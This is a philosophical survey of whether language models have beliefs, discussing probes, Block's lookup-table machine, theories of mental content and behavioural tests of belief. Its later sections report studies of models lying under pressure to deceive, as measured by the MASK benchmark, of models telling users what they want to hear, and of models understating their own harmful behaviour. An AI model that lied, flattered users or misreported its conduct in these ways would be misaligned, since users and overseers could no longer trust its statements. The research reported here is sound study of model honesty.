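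Language models often change their answers when a user rewords a question. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model with stable beliefs might do this because it also has a stable desire to please, so the changes need not mean that it lacks settled beliefs. Another possibility is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Both explanations need support from further behaviour, because an interpreter who could invent a new desire or agent for every awkward answer could attribute any belief at all.

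Language models that work as agents give interpretationists more evidence to work with. A coding agent divides a task into steps, runs tests and tries something else when they fail, and it is natural to say that it believes a test failed because of a certain bug. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the agent's goals, sessions start with no memory of earlier ones, and training and instructions may encourage conflicting behaviour. They conclude that it is an open question whether language models have beliefs by this standard. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also take an interpretationist approach, considering which desires best explain a chatbot's behaviour.

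An interpretationist treats internal states only as evidence of what a system would do, so she has no reason to attribute a belief on the basis of a state that affects no behaviour. If models A and B produce the same outputs for every input and have the same surroundings, she will attribute the same beliefs to both, even if a probe finds the Canberra ranking only in A.

### Belief as an internal representation

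Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content and the right causal role. A desire can have the same content but a different role. Believing that it is raining leads someone to expect a wet street, while wanting it to rain may lead her to check the forecast. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that these representations have parts and structure, as sentences do, and that thinking consists of operations on them.

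Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a similar theory in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018). They think beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that psychologists can find out what makes such a relation a belief by studying how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. A theory based only on the resulting pattern of behaviour would leave out these processes.

Schwitzgebel replies that such research describes human belief, or perhaps mammalian belief, and that belief in general should not depend on details of human architecture. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who act, feel and reason alike but have different internal structures. If we said that Trina "believes" plaid dungarees are hideous and Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a word for what they share, and we would use that word far more often. A representationalist can accept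 much of this by describing the causal role abstractly enough that quite different internal structures could fill it. But an internal state would still have to fill the role, and a huge table of stored answers might have no such state.

If the Canberra state has no effects at all, a representationalist will agree that it is not a belief, because it has no causal role. But a state might have effects inside the model and still never shape an answer. The model might, for example, combine it with information about distances before a later component suppresses the result. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in neuroscience, where activity in the prefrontal cortex may hold something in working memory that never affects behaviour because the person turns out not to need it. A representationalist can count such a state as a belief if it plays the right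 role up to the point of suppression. Dispositionalists have to decide whether the suppression destroys a disposition or only hides it.

### Putnam's super-Spartans

In *Brains and Behavior* (1963), Hilary Putnam argued that pain is not a disposition to behave in certain ways. He imagined "super-Spartans", who consider it shameful to show pain and have trained themselves never to wince or scream. They feel pain as we do and will calmly say so. He then imagined a more extreme community whose members do not admit to pain and pretend not to know what the word means. Their children share these attitudes from birth. If such people are possible, someone can be in pain with no disposition to show it.

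Putnam also imagined how outsiders might discover this community's pain. Scientists learn to decode people's unspoken thoughts from waves that their brains give off, and they find that the community's thoughts are full of pain and of determination to hide it. Their method would be the equivalent of a probe.

Dispositionalists can reply that these people do have a disposition to wince, but their resolve masks it. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, even though it would survive a fall. Schwitzgebel similarly thinks that paralysis can excuse someone from showing a belief in behaviour. Putnam's supporters can answer that a resolve to hide pain is itself a mental state, so the dispositionalist has not explained pain in terms of behaviour alone.

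To avoid this, a dispositionalist can define all the mental states together, using a method of David Lewis's. On this method, some states are related in specified ways to one another, to what happens to the person and to what the person does, and pain and the resolve to hide it are two of those states. This works if the resolve would fail in some circumstances, say under anaesthetic or in extreme old age. If it would never fail, then "in pain and hiding it" and "not in pain" fit the person's behaviour equally well, and an interpretationist would probably prefer the simpler description. Schwitzgebel can still say that the person is in pain, because his dispositions include conscious experiences. He couldn't say the same about belief*, because it leaves experience out.

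In a language model, the masking reply depends on what it would take to remove the mask. If an unusual prompt would get the model to say "Canberra", that answer is already among its output dispositions, but it is not if only further training would do so, because training changes the weights and so changes what the model would output for each input. A dispositionalist could also count what the model would say after further training, but she would then have to distinguish training that uncovers a belief from training that teaches the model something new.

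### Block's machine that looks up every reply

Putnam described people who have a mental state without the behaviour that normally goes with it. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the opposite case, a machine that behaves as if it had a mental state it lacks. Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour, an enormous but finite number. When someone types an opening line, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that line, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines and continues in the same way.

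Block imagines a machine that could talk sensibly about anything for an hour by looking up its replies in an immense table of stored answers. He thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence in the conversation would belong to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it. If Block is right and Model B is a table of this kind, Model A may have beliefs that Model B lacks, even though their outputs are the same.

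Nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett argues that this combinatorial explosion makes the machine irrelevant to real tests of intelligence, because no real system could pass a demanding test in this way. This is a good reply for those who treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, but it doesn't help those who think having a mind consists in behaving in certain ways, because Block's argument against that view requires only that the machine be conceivable.

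A dispositionalist can also accept that the machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel points out that purely behavioural theories already imply that an object made of solid balsa wood thinks plaid dungarees are hideous, if it would always act and react like someone who thinks so. By the same reasoning, B would believe* whatever A believes*. This sounds less strange beside his example of an alien who recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, because most of us would say that the alien finds them hideous without first asking what was inside its head.

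Another reply appeals to what would happen if someone damaged the two systems. Deleting one entry from B's table would change one answer, whereas removing the Canberra state from A might change its answers about distances, embassies and the seat of parliament. This difference in how the systems are organised seems relevant to whether they have beliefs. But it concerns how each system's outputs depend on its internal parts, so a dispositionalist who relies on it has given up the idea that only output dispositions matter.

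Block's case makes it hard to maintain that behaviour alone determines what a system believes. It gives less support to the claim that any particular neural network has beliefs, because a network could be organised quite differently from a lookup table and still lack whatever internal organisation belief requires.

### What gives a state its content

Even if A has an internal state with a causal role like that of a belief, something must make that state about Canberra's being the capital. Informational theories start from the way smoke carries information about fire. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed that a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given that state and certain background conditions, is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable, and a successful probe is good evidence of information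 in this weaker sense.

These definitions do not explain how a state could be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a case of Fodor's to show why. Suppose that when a certain internal state occurs, the person is seeing a dog 95 per cent of the time and a horse in poor light the other 5 per cent. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes an error. But given the state, the probability of a dog is only 0.95, while the probability of "a dog or a badly lit horse" is 1. On Dretske's definition, the state therefore carries information about the wider category and is never wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

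A probe that seems to detect truth raises the same problem. Suppose it gives high scores to both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The model may represent both sentences as true and be wrong about the second, or it may represent both as widely believed and perhaps be right about both. Herrmann and Levinstein note that for the settled factual claims researchers use to train probes, being true coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to check online or being believed by most Westerners.

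Dretske tried to solve the problem by appealing to the period in which a system learns to use the state. The state's content is what it carried information about by the end of that period, so if something else triggers it later, that can be an error. Fodor objected that a badly lit horse would also have triggered the state during the learning period if one had come along. Wu (2026) adds in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that a system needs a suitable internal organisation before it can learn to respond to an indicator, so Dretske assumes part of what he set out to explain.

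Fodor's own solution depends on which causes of a thought would still trigger it if the others did not. A mule with painted stripes can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped triggering the thought, painted mules would stop too. But zebras would still trigger it if painted mules did not, so on Fodor's account the thought is about zebras.

On structural theories, a state represents something because the relations among internal states mirror the relations among the things they stand for, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that gives this idea some support in language models. The researchers gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, examples pairing numerical codes for shades of red with their names. GPT-3 could then name shades of blue from their codes, although it had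 seen no blue examples. It seems to have learned how colours relate to one another and to have needed only a few examples to connect those relations to the codes.

Structure alone rarely determines content, because the same relations can hold among different things. If reversing the colours preserved every similarity between shades, a structural theory would assign Shoemaker's patient the same colour contents before and after her operations. It also matters which relations the system uses. The hidden patterns in Braun and colleagues' network traced the outline of an elephant, but that is no reason to think the network represented elephants.

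Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the animal respond to. These functions come from natural selection. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood explains why selection preserved hearts. A state can misrepresent because it can fail to do what selection favoured it for, but its function doesn't always settle what counts as an error. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects and helps them catch flies. A toad that snaps at a moving pellet has misrepresented the pellet if the state represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving objects.

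Davidson's "Swampman" is a well-known problem for theories that make content depend on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of a living person. The copy has no evolutionary past, so on these theories its states have no content, even though it talks and acts like the original. As Landau and Keren explain, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. But he thinks they can acquire it as Swampman interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure, because learning and design, like evolution, can give a state a function.

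Language models have a history of this kind. Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce prediction errors, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this is close enough to natural selection for a teleosemantic theory. But training can select a state only through its effect on outputs. If the Canberra state never affected an output during training, it acquired no function and has no content on this theory. If it once helped the model predict text, and later training cut it off from the answers, it could keep its function, as a disused organ may. A teleosemanticist could then say that the state still represents Canberra as the capital.

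### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues found that neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use "representation" for three different things, which they arrange in levels. At the first level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals and in a format the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use the state, so the state has to affect what happens next. They don't claim the later levels are more correct, since each suits different research.

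At the first level, representations are almost everywhere. A question that names a country already carries all the information about which city is its capital, because the country determines the capital. The activations f(X) that a network computes from the question X can't carry more information about the capital C than the question does. Formally, I(f(X); C) ≤ I(X; C), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The network can only make that information easier to use.

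The second level therefore considers format. The retina carries information about which objects a person is looking at, but identifying them takes several more stages of processing in the brain. An encrypted file contains its original text, but only someone with the key can use it. Researchers often treat information as usable if a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, can read it. This is a reasonable test if later parts of the network perform similarly simple operations, but it depends on a guess about what those parts can do.

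A system may also contain a usable state that it doesn't use. Baker and colleagues describe people who watch a field of moving dots and judge its overall direction. Several brain areas may carry information about the movement in a usable format, but only some may affect the judgment. Neuroscientists have good evidence that the middle temporal area does, because stimulating it changes which direction monkeys report. The Canberra state could likewise count as a representation at the first two levels but not the third.

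The levels also treat error differently. At the first level, a state that occurs for both faces and face-like power sockets represents the wider category and is never wrong. At the second, researchers can say that the state's function is to detect faces, so it misrepresents the socket. This answers the disjunction problem only if they are right about the function. At the third, a state misrepresents if it makes the system act as though something false were true, as when someone reaches for an object that isn't there.

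A system can also misuse accurate information. Someone wearing prism glasses may reach to one side of a cup even though her visual system still has enough information to locate it. A language model might likewise have accurate information about Australia's capital but misuse it and answer "Sydney". To tell whether the model is misusing accurate information or has an internal state that misrepresents Sydney as the capital, researchers would have to find out how later parts of the network use that state.

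### Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside language models because the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs do not carry over. One such way is to pay a person according to how accurate her stated probability turns out to be. If she states probability x, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If her actual probability is p, her expected payment is highest when x = p, so she has a reason to report p honestly. The payment gives a language model no such reason, because the model has no use for money.

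One proposal gives four conditions that a state can meet to varying degrees. The more fully a state meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. A probe that scores sentences as true or false from a model's activations might give "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a high score while the model answers "Sydney".

The probe's scores should first be accurate on claims where we expect the model to be right, such as claims about the capitals of France and Japan. A state can be false in a particular case, but if it were mostly false, it could not help explain why the model answers so many questions well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with Davidson's interpreter, who starts from obvious matters. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided reasonableness would be much harder to test.

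Coherence requires the scores to fit together. "Australia's capital is Canberra" should score about the same as the original sentence, and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" should score low. The probe should also handle combined sentences, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Paris is in France". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities of the two answers should add up to 1. Coherence alone is too weak a condition, though, since what most people believe about capitals may be coherent too.

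The third condition is uniformity. A method that reads the model's beliefs about capitals should also work for its beliefs about the makers of buses or the sizes of numbers. Otherwise, a researcher would have no reason to trust the probe on a subject where she could not check the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the condition is partly a matter of convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for different subjects would still, in some sense, have beliefs. Early probes for truth did badly on the first three conditions when researchers added negated sentences.

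Finally, the model must use the state as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If a researcher pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, the switch is evidence that it was using the state. In the Canberra case, the model's direct answer is already "Sydney" and might not change. The researcher could instead ask how far the capital is from Sydney and see whether the answer moves away from 250 kilometres.

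This test is difficult because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs, but they give different answers. If no question reveals an effect of the Canberra state, the state fails the use condition, even if it meets the other three.

### Representing without believing

In *Are language models rational?*, Thomas Hofweber and his co-authors hold that a state is a belief only if its standard of correctness is truth. A state with a clear content and a role in the model's answers might therefore not be a belief. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen, whereas imagining the same thing is not defective just because it is false.

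That is why a model trained only to predict text may believe nothing, even if it has a detailed internal picture of the world. A simpler but inaccurate picture might predict the text better. Much like Coelho Mollo and Millière, they hold that if people reward a chatbot's truthful answers in further training, the states that this training selects can become beliefs.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the rewards closely follow the truth. People reward what seems true to them, which may be false, and they may also reward what they like to hear. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. If training mainly selected for that, the standard of correctness for the model's internal states might be approval rather than truth. The case for truth as the standard is stronger where the rewards depend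 on facts that someone has checked.

### Chalmers's search for propositional attitudes

Chalmers proposes explaining AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. A propositional attitude is a way of relating to a content, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. Researchers who study the inside of a network often identify the concepts active in it. In his example, finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active does not establish which proposition the system represents, or whether the system believes that proposition or is only considering it.

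As a goal for this research, he proposes a "thought logger", which would record a system's attitudes as they arise. It might record that the model judges Canberra to be the capital or has the goal of pleasing the user. The log couldn't include everything a system believes, because people and perhaps models believe indefinitely many things they are not currently thinking about. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's weights would hold these standing beliefs, while its activations would hold whatever it is representing at the moment. A complete log of the activations could therefore still omit most of what the model believes.

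Existing methods each supply only part of what a thought logger would need. A probe tests for a property researchers have chosen in advance, so it is unlikely to reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recurring features without using labels, can turn up unexpected concepts, but they produce a list of concepts rather than a proposition. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another network's activations. An oracle can produce a whole sentence, such as "the model thinks the capital is Canberra", but, like a probe, it may be relying on what it learned in its own training.

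A thought logger also needs a theory of which internal states are attitudes and what their contents are. A logger built on a purely informational theory would record the unused Canberra state as a representation that Canberra is the capital. One built on Fodor's theory would leave the state out because it has no causal role. One built on a teleosemantic theory might need the model's training history to determine whether to record it.

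## Behavioural tests of when outputs reveal a belief

No tool directly records a model's thoughts, so researchers who want to know what it believes usually start with what it says. This works well with people. If someone tells you that Canberra is the capital of Australia, you can normally conclude that she believes it, because few people have a reason to mislead you about this.

A person who says "Canberra is the capital of Australia" doesn't necessarily believe it. She may be reading the sentence aloud from a quiz card or speaking a line in a play, in which case she isn't asserting it. If she is lying, she asserts it without believing it. If she is guessing, she may think Canberra only slightly more likely than Melbourne. Her words are the same in every case, and a language model's answer might be like any of them.

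### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences can be true even though nobody can sensibly assert them. An example is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true of a speaker, because it can rain without her believing it. She can say the same thing about a friend, or about what she believed yesterday, but it sounds absurd if she says it about herself now. Moore explained that a speaker who asserts something implies that she believes it. The first half of the sentence implies that she believes it is raining, and the second half denies this.

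On this explanation, the absurdity comes from the act of asserting. Someone looking at the Müller-Lyer figure can say "That line looks longer, but I don't believe it is" without absurdity, because she doesn't assert that the line is longer. The absurdity should also disappear if a speaker reads the first half of a Moorean sentence aloud without asserting it.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models are sensitive to this difference. They took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and added "but I don't believe that" to make a Moorean sentence, "but that's okay" to make a coherent one, and "but it isn't" to make a contradiction. They then asked 12 models (11 open ones and Claude Haiku 5.5) whether each sentence made sense as a sincere statement by a speaker called Robin. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most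 often, the Moorean sentences less often, and the contradictions least often. People rank them in the same order. Rewording the Moorean sentences generally did not make the models more willing to accept them, so the models were probably not just reacting to familiar wording.

In the reading-aloud test, a teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models accepted this Moorean sentence more often when Robin was reading aloud than when Robin asserted it, by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning on and 40 points with it off. The classroom setting had much less effect on other sentences. It raised acceptance of the coherent sentence by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. In the same classroom, Robin also says "It's my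 turn, but I don't believe that", which is not read from the worksheet. Acceptance of that sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

A model could give these answers by working out what Robin would have to believe to speak sincerely, or by reproducing what philosophers have written about such sentences. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that differed in the facts, in Robin's evidence and beliefs, and in what she was doing. They asked each model which sentences Robin might say in each situation and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said a given sentence. A model that reasons about the speaker should give matching answers to the two questions.

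Most models did not. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't, as when someone on a glass skywalk has seen the safety inspection and still expects the floor to give way. Haiku, the Gemma models and most of the Qwen models did not expect Robin to use the Moorean sentence there. But when given the Moorean sentence first, they attributed it to someone in that situation. With reasoning on, such mismatches occurred in 27 to 58 per cent of the situations where a model had ruled the sentence out, depending on the model family.

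The models' written reasoning suggests that they were recalling a rule. When they saw the sentence without context, in about 70 per cent of the reasoning traces they cited Moore's paradox, or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. No model reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert in any of the traces.

This evidence is suggestive, though Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The mismatched answers also have a more innocent explanation. Someone who hears an odd sentence has to make sense of it, and she may settle on a situation from which she would never have predicted that sentence.

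The study also provides little evidence about models' own assertions, because it tests how they judge Robin's. An actor can know that assertion implies belief while speaking lines she does not believe, and a model might apply the same rule correctly while producing text that expresses no belief. Judging Moorean sentences correctly is therefore not enough to show that a model's own statements reveal what it believes.

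### One degree of belief behind many answers

A pattern across different kinds of answer is better evidence of a belief than a single statement. If someone says rain is likely, packs an umbrella and turns down a bet on a dry afternoon, one belief explains all three. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder test whether language models' answers fit together in this way.

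They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment with two conditions and judges which produced the higher average result.

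Each case came with 16 differently framed questions. One asked for a probability, and two asked the model to choose among five categories, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease, and the other 12 formed four sets of three equivalent decisions. In one set, the model had to:

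- screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent;
- accept or decline a bet that would win 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise;
- decide whether to screen if missing a case was four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

If p is the probability of disease, the bet wins 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 0.2. The costs lead to the same threshold. Anyone with a settled degree of belief who cared only about the average result should therefore give the same yes-or-no answer to all three. The other sets used thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 per cent.

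Smolin and Wilder suppose that the model has a single degree of belief z about each case, between 0 and 1, and that all 16 answers depend on it. For yes-or-no decisions, they use the formula

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z)

Here a = 1 means the model's answer is yes, and the logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. α shifts the point at which the answer switches from no to yes, and β, which is always positive, sets how sharply it switches. Each question has its own α and β, but z is the same for every question about a case.

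Suppose z = 0.8, α = 0 and β = 2. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, with a logit of about 1.39. Doubling the logit gives 2.77, or odds of 16 to 1, so the model answers yes with a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. With these values of α and β, it is equally likely to answer yes or no when z is 0.5. If the question set a threshold of 20 per cent, a model that followed the instruction would switch from no to yes at z = 0.2 instead. With β still at 2, that requires an α of about 2.77, which raises the probability of a yes at z = 0.8 to 0.996.

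The test is informative only if the formula is simple, because with a complicated enough decoding rule, a single number could encode any list of answers, however incoherent. In this formula, a higher z can only make a yes more likely. Smolin and Wilder also assume that z accounts for everything the answers to a case have in common. When they tried a version with two hidden numbers and another with more flexible curves, neither predicted noticeably better.

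They estimated α and β for each question from one group of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgements.

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered roughly 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the answers. Weaker models' answers were much harder to predict.

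In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder replaced logit(z) with logit(z) − logit(τ), where τ is the threshold that a question implies, so that the same α and β could serve for every framing. They then fitted the formula to two framings, such as thresholds and costs, and used it to predict the model's bets. They also predicted decisions in a domain they had left out. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but got worse for the weaker ones.

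Weaker models also often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. A person who dislikes risk might do the same, so this inconsistency does not rule out a belief. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have something like degrees of belief but translate them unreliably into decisions. The strongest model they examined for this showed little sign of the problem. Asking the best models for a probability also worked well, giving over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive accuracy of a z inferred from all the other answers.

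Smolin and Wilder studied one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, which are a small part of what people use language models for. They claim only that attributing beliefs helps predict what models do, and accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything. They leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and warn against assuming that models form or revise beliefs as people do.

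Another difficulty is that the prompts ask the model to give its reasoning before it answers. A capable model could estimate the probability afresh each time, write it down and apply the rule in the question. Its answers would then agree because it had repeated much the same calculation, even if it had no lasting belief about the probability. A model that consistently played a part could also fit a single z. For example, if told to answer as a doctor who overdiagnoses kidney disease, it might give 16 answers that all agree on an inflated probability.

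This method can still reveal something that a model doesn't report. If a model reported a probability of 0.1 but made decisions consistent with 0.4, the mismatch would be a reason to doubt the report. But Smolin and Wilder infer z from outputs, so their method cannot reveal content that no output reflects.

### Doubts about degrees of confidence

A number can predict a model's choices without being a state that causes them. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish two senses of "degree of confidence". It can mean a real mental state that helps produce behaviour, or a number that makes an agent's choices come out as rational. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean the first, because these researchers hope to learn how a model processes a question or whether it is honest about its uncertainty.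 Smolin and Wilder's results directly support only attributions of confidence in something closer to the second sense.

Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that language models have such mental states, but find the evidence inconclusive. They argue that even if the states exist, the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

The simplest test is to ask a model how confident it is in a claim. Its answer might be 75 per cent for the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but sampling again could produce a different figure, so a single report is an unreliable guide to any underlying confidence.

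A researcher could instead ask the model to name the capital 100 times and count how often it says "Canberra". But this count depends on settings that the user controls. One is temperature, a number by which the software divides the model's raw scores for the possible tokens before turning them into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds and raises the probability to 0.94, while doubling it takes their square root and lowers the probability to 0.67. The model's weights are the same throughout, so it would be strange to say that its confidence had changed.

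Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from the full range of tokens. Smolin and Wilder also used a temperature of 1. Sampling this way avoids distorting how often each answer appears, but it doesn't explain why that frequency should match the model's confidence in the answer.

Reading confidence directly from token probabilities raises a different problem, because they measure how likely the model is to produce a word, not how likely it takes a claim to be true. If the question is "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", a researcher could add up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes", "sure" and other ways of agreeing, then divide by the total for all the ways of agreeing or disagreeing. But that leaves out "probably", which also expresses a view, and it is unclear how to combine a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" with a 12 per cent probability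 of "probably". The probabilities may also change with the wording of the question.

Smolin and Wilder's method avoids some of these problems because it does not treat any single answer as the belief and checks whether different framings lead to the same z. But it sets the scale of z by assuming that the probabilities a model reports equal z on average. If a model's reports were always too cautious, a z of 0.8 would not mean 80 per cent confidence. The method therefore gives better evidence about which of two claims a model is more confident in than about how confident it is in either.

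### What models say under pressure

A liar can be as coherent as an honest person, so Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, look for lies by comparing what a model says under pressure to deceive with what it says without that pressure. They take a model's answer to a factual question without pressure to be its belief, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They count a statement as a lie if it differs from that belief and the model intends someone to accept it as true.

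The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Each concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). A pressure prompt describes a situation in which honesty would conflict with some other aim. To establish the model's belief, the researchers ask a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter. A second language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program checks whether the claims match. The automatic verdicts agreed with the researchers' own 86.4 per cent of the time on 150 hand-labelled examples.

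In *The MASK Benchmark*, the rate of lying among ten leading models ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. In a separate analysis of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). In a forum post about the paper, the researchers say that other measures of honesty gave weaker correlations, and that they are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

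Some later models score much better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the highest honesty score is 96.28 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.33 per cent with extended reasoning, compared with 72.27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it. But the score is the percentage of responses that are not lies, so it includes evasions and cases where the model has no consistent belief. According to Scale Labs, such cases make up about 25 to 35 per cent of responses. A model with a score of 96 might therefore have told the truth outright only about two thirds of the time.

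*Smarter Models Lie Less*, a LessWrong post, criticises this scoring method and asks for the rate of honest answers as well. One of the researchers defends the method in a comment on *The MASK Benchmark*, arguing that a model that always evades the question tells no outright lies. The researcher concedes there that the benchmark counts lies of omission as evasion and so does not measure them.

In some of these examples, the model may also not be asserting anything. In about a fifth of the leaderboard examples, it has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and in about an eighth it has to produce disinformation. A model that complies may have done something harmful, but the text might be no more its own assertion than the worksheet sentence is Robin's. Ren and colleagues design the examples so that someone could plausibly use the responses to deceive people, but they do not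 check each response for an intention to mislead. They do leave out obvious role-play, as well as prompts that claim new evidence, since those might change what the model believes.

In a further 27 per cent of the leaderboard examples, the instructions state the relevant fact and encourage the model to say something else. These examples have no neutral question, and the designers assume that the model believes the stated fact.

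Ren and colleagues report that models acknowledge their lies when asked about them, and take this as support for the benchmark. But a model can compare its earlier statement with the facts, as any other reader could. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including MASK. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to what they did (a correlation of 0.04). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but the models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models also understated harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will lie under pressure should therefore test it rather than ask it.

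### Which entity has the belief

Someone lies only if she believes something different from what she says. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer to a pressure prompt, so calling the second answer a lie assumes that the same entity gave both. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses several entities that might hold a belief.

If an AI system has beliefs, one candidate for what holds them is the model itself, meaning the architecture and weights that every conversation shares. But a model can behave so differently from one conversation to the next that it may have no consistent set of beliefs. The hardware is an even less natural candidate, since a conversation can move between servers in different cities and a server can handle many conversations at once. A better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation,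 wherever the computation takes place. David Chalmers prefers the thread, which is the whole conversation, even if the company switches models partway through.

Jonathan Birch rejects all of these, arguing that little besides the transcript and the weights connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also carries information forward from the activations at earlier tokens. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A state representing "rabbit" became active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model had taken over mid-line, it would have had to compute new activations from the text and might have chosen a different ending. Beckmann and Butlin think this favours the virtual instance over the thread.

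A persona is a stable character with recognisable values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that companies train chatbots to be. A long conversation can push a model into a different persona, such as a character that claims to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a mind might be the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, or the machinery that produces that persona in every conversation. In some of the experiments they cite, probe readings for truth changed with the persona.

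An obvious objection to the view that a change of persona creates a new mind is that a persona is more like a personality than a mind. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, but most people would say he was still the same person. He kept his memories, and a model that changes persona in the middle of a conversation can likewise draw on everything that came before. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this counts against the view, but they don't think it is decisive.

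Smolin and Wilder ran an experiment that bears on whether to attribute a belief to the model or to a single conversation. They had two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict answers that followed another, but not as well as they predicted other answers that followed the same reasoning.

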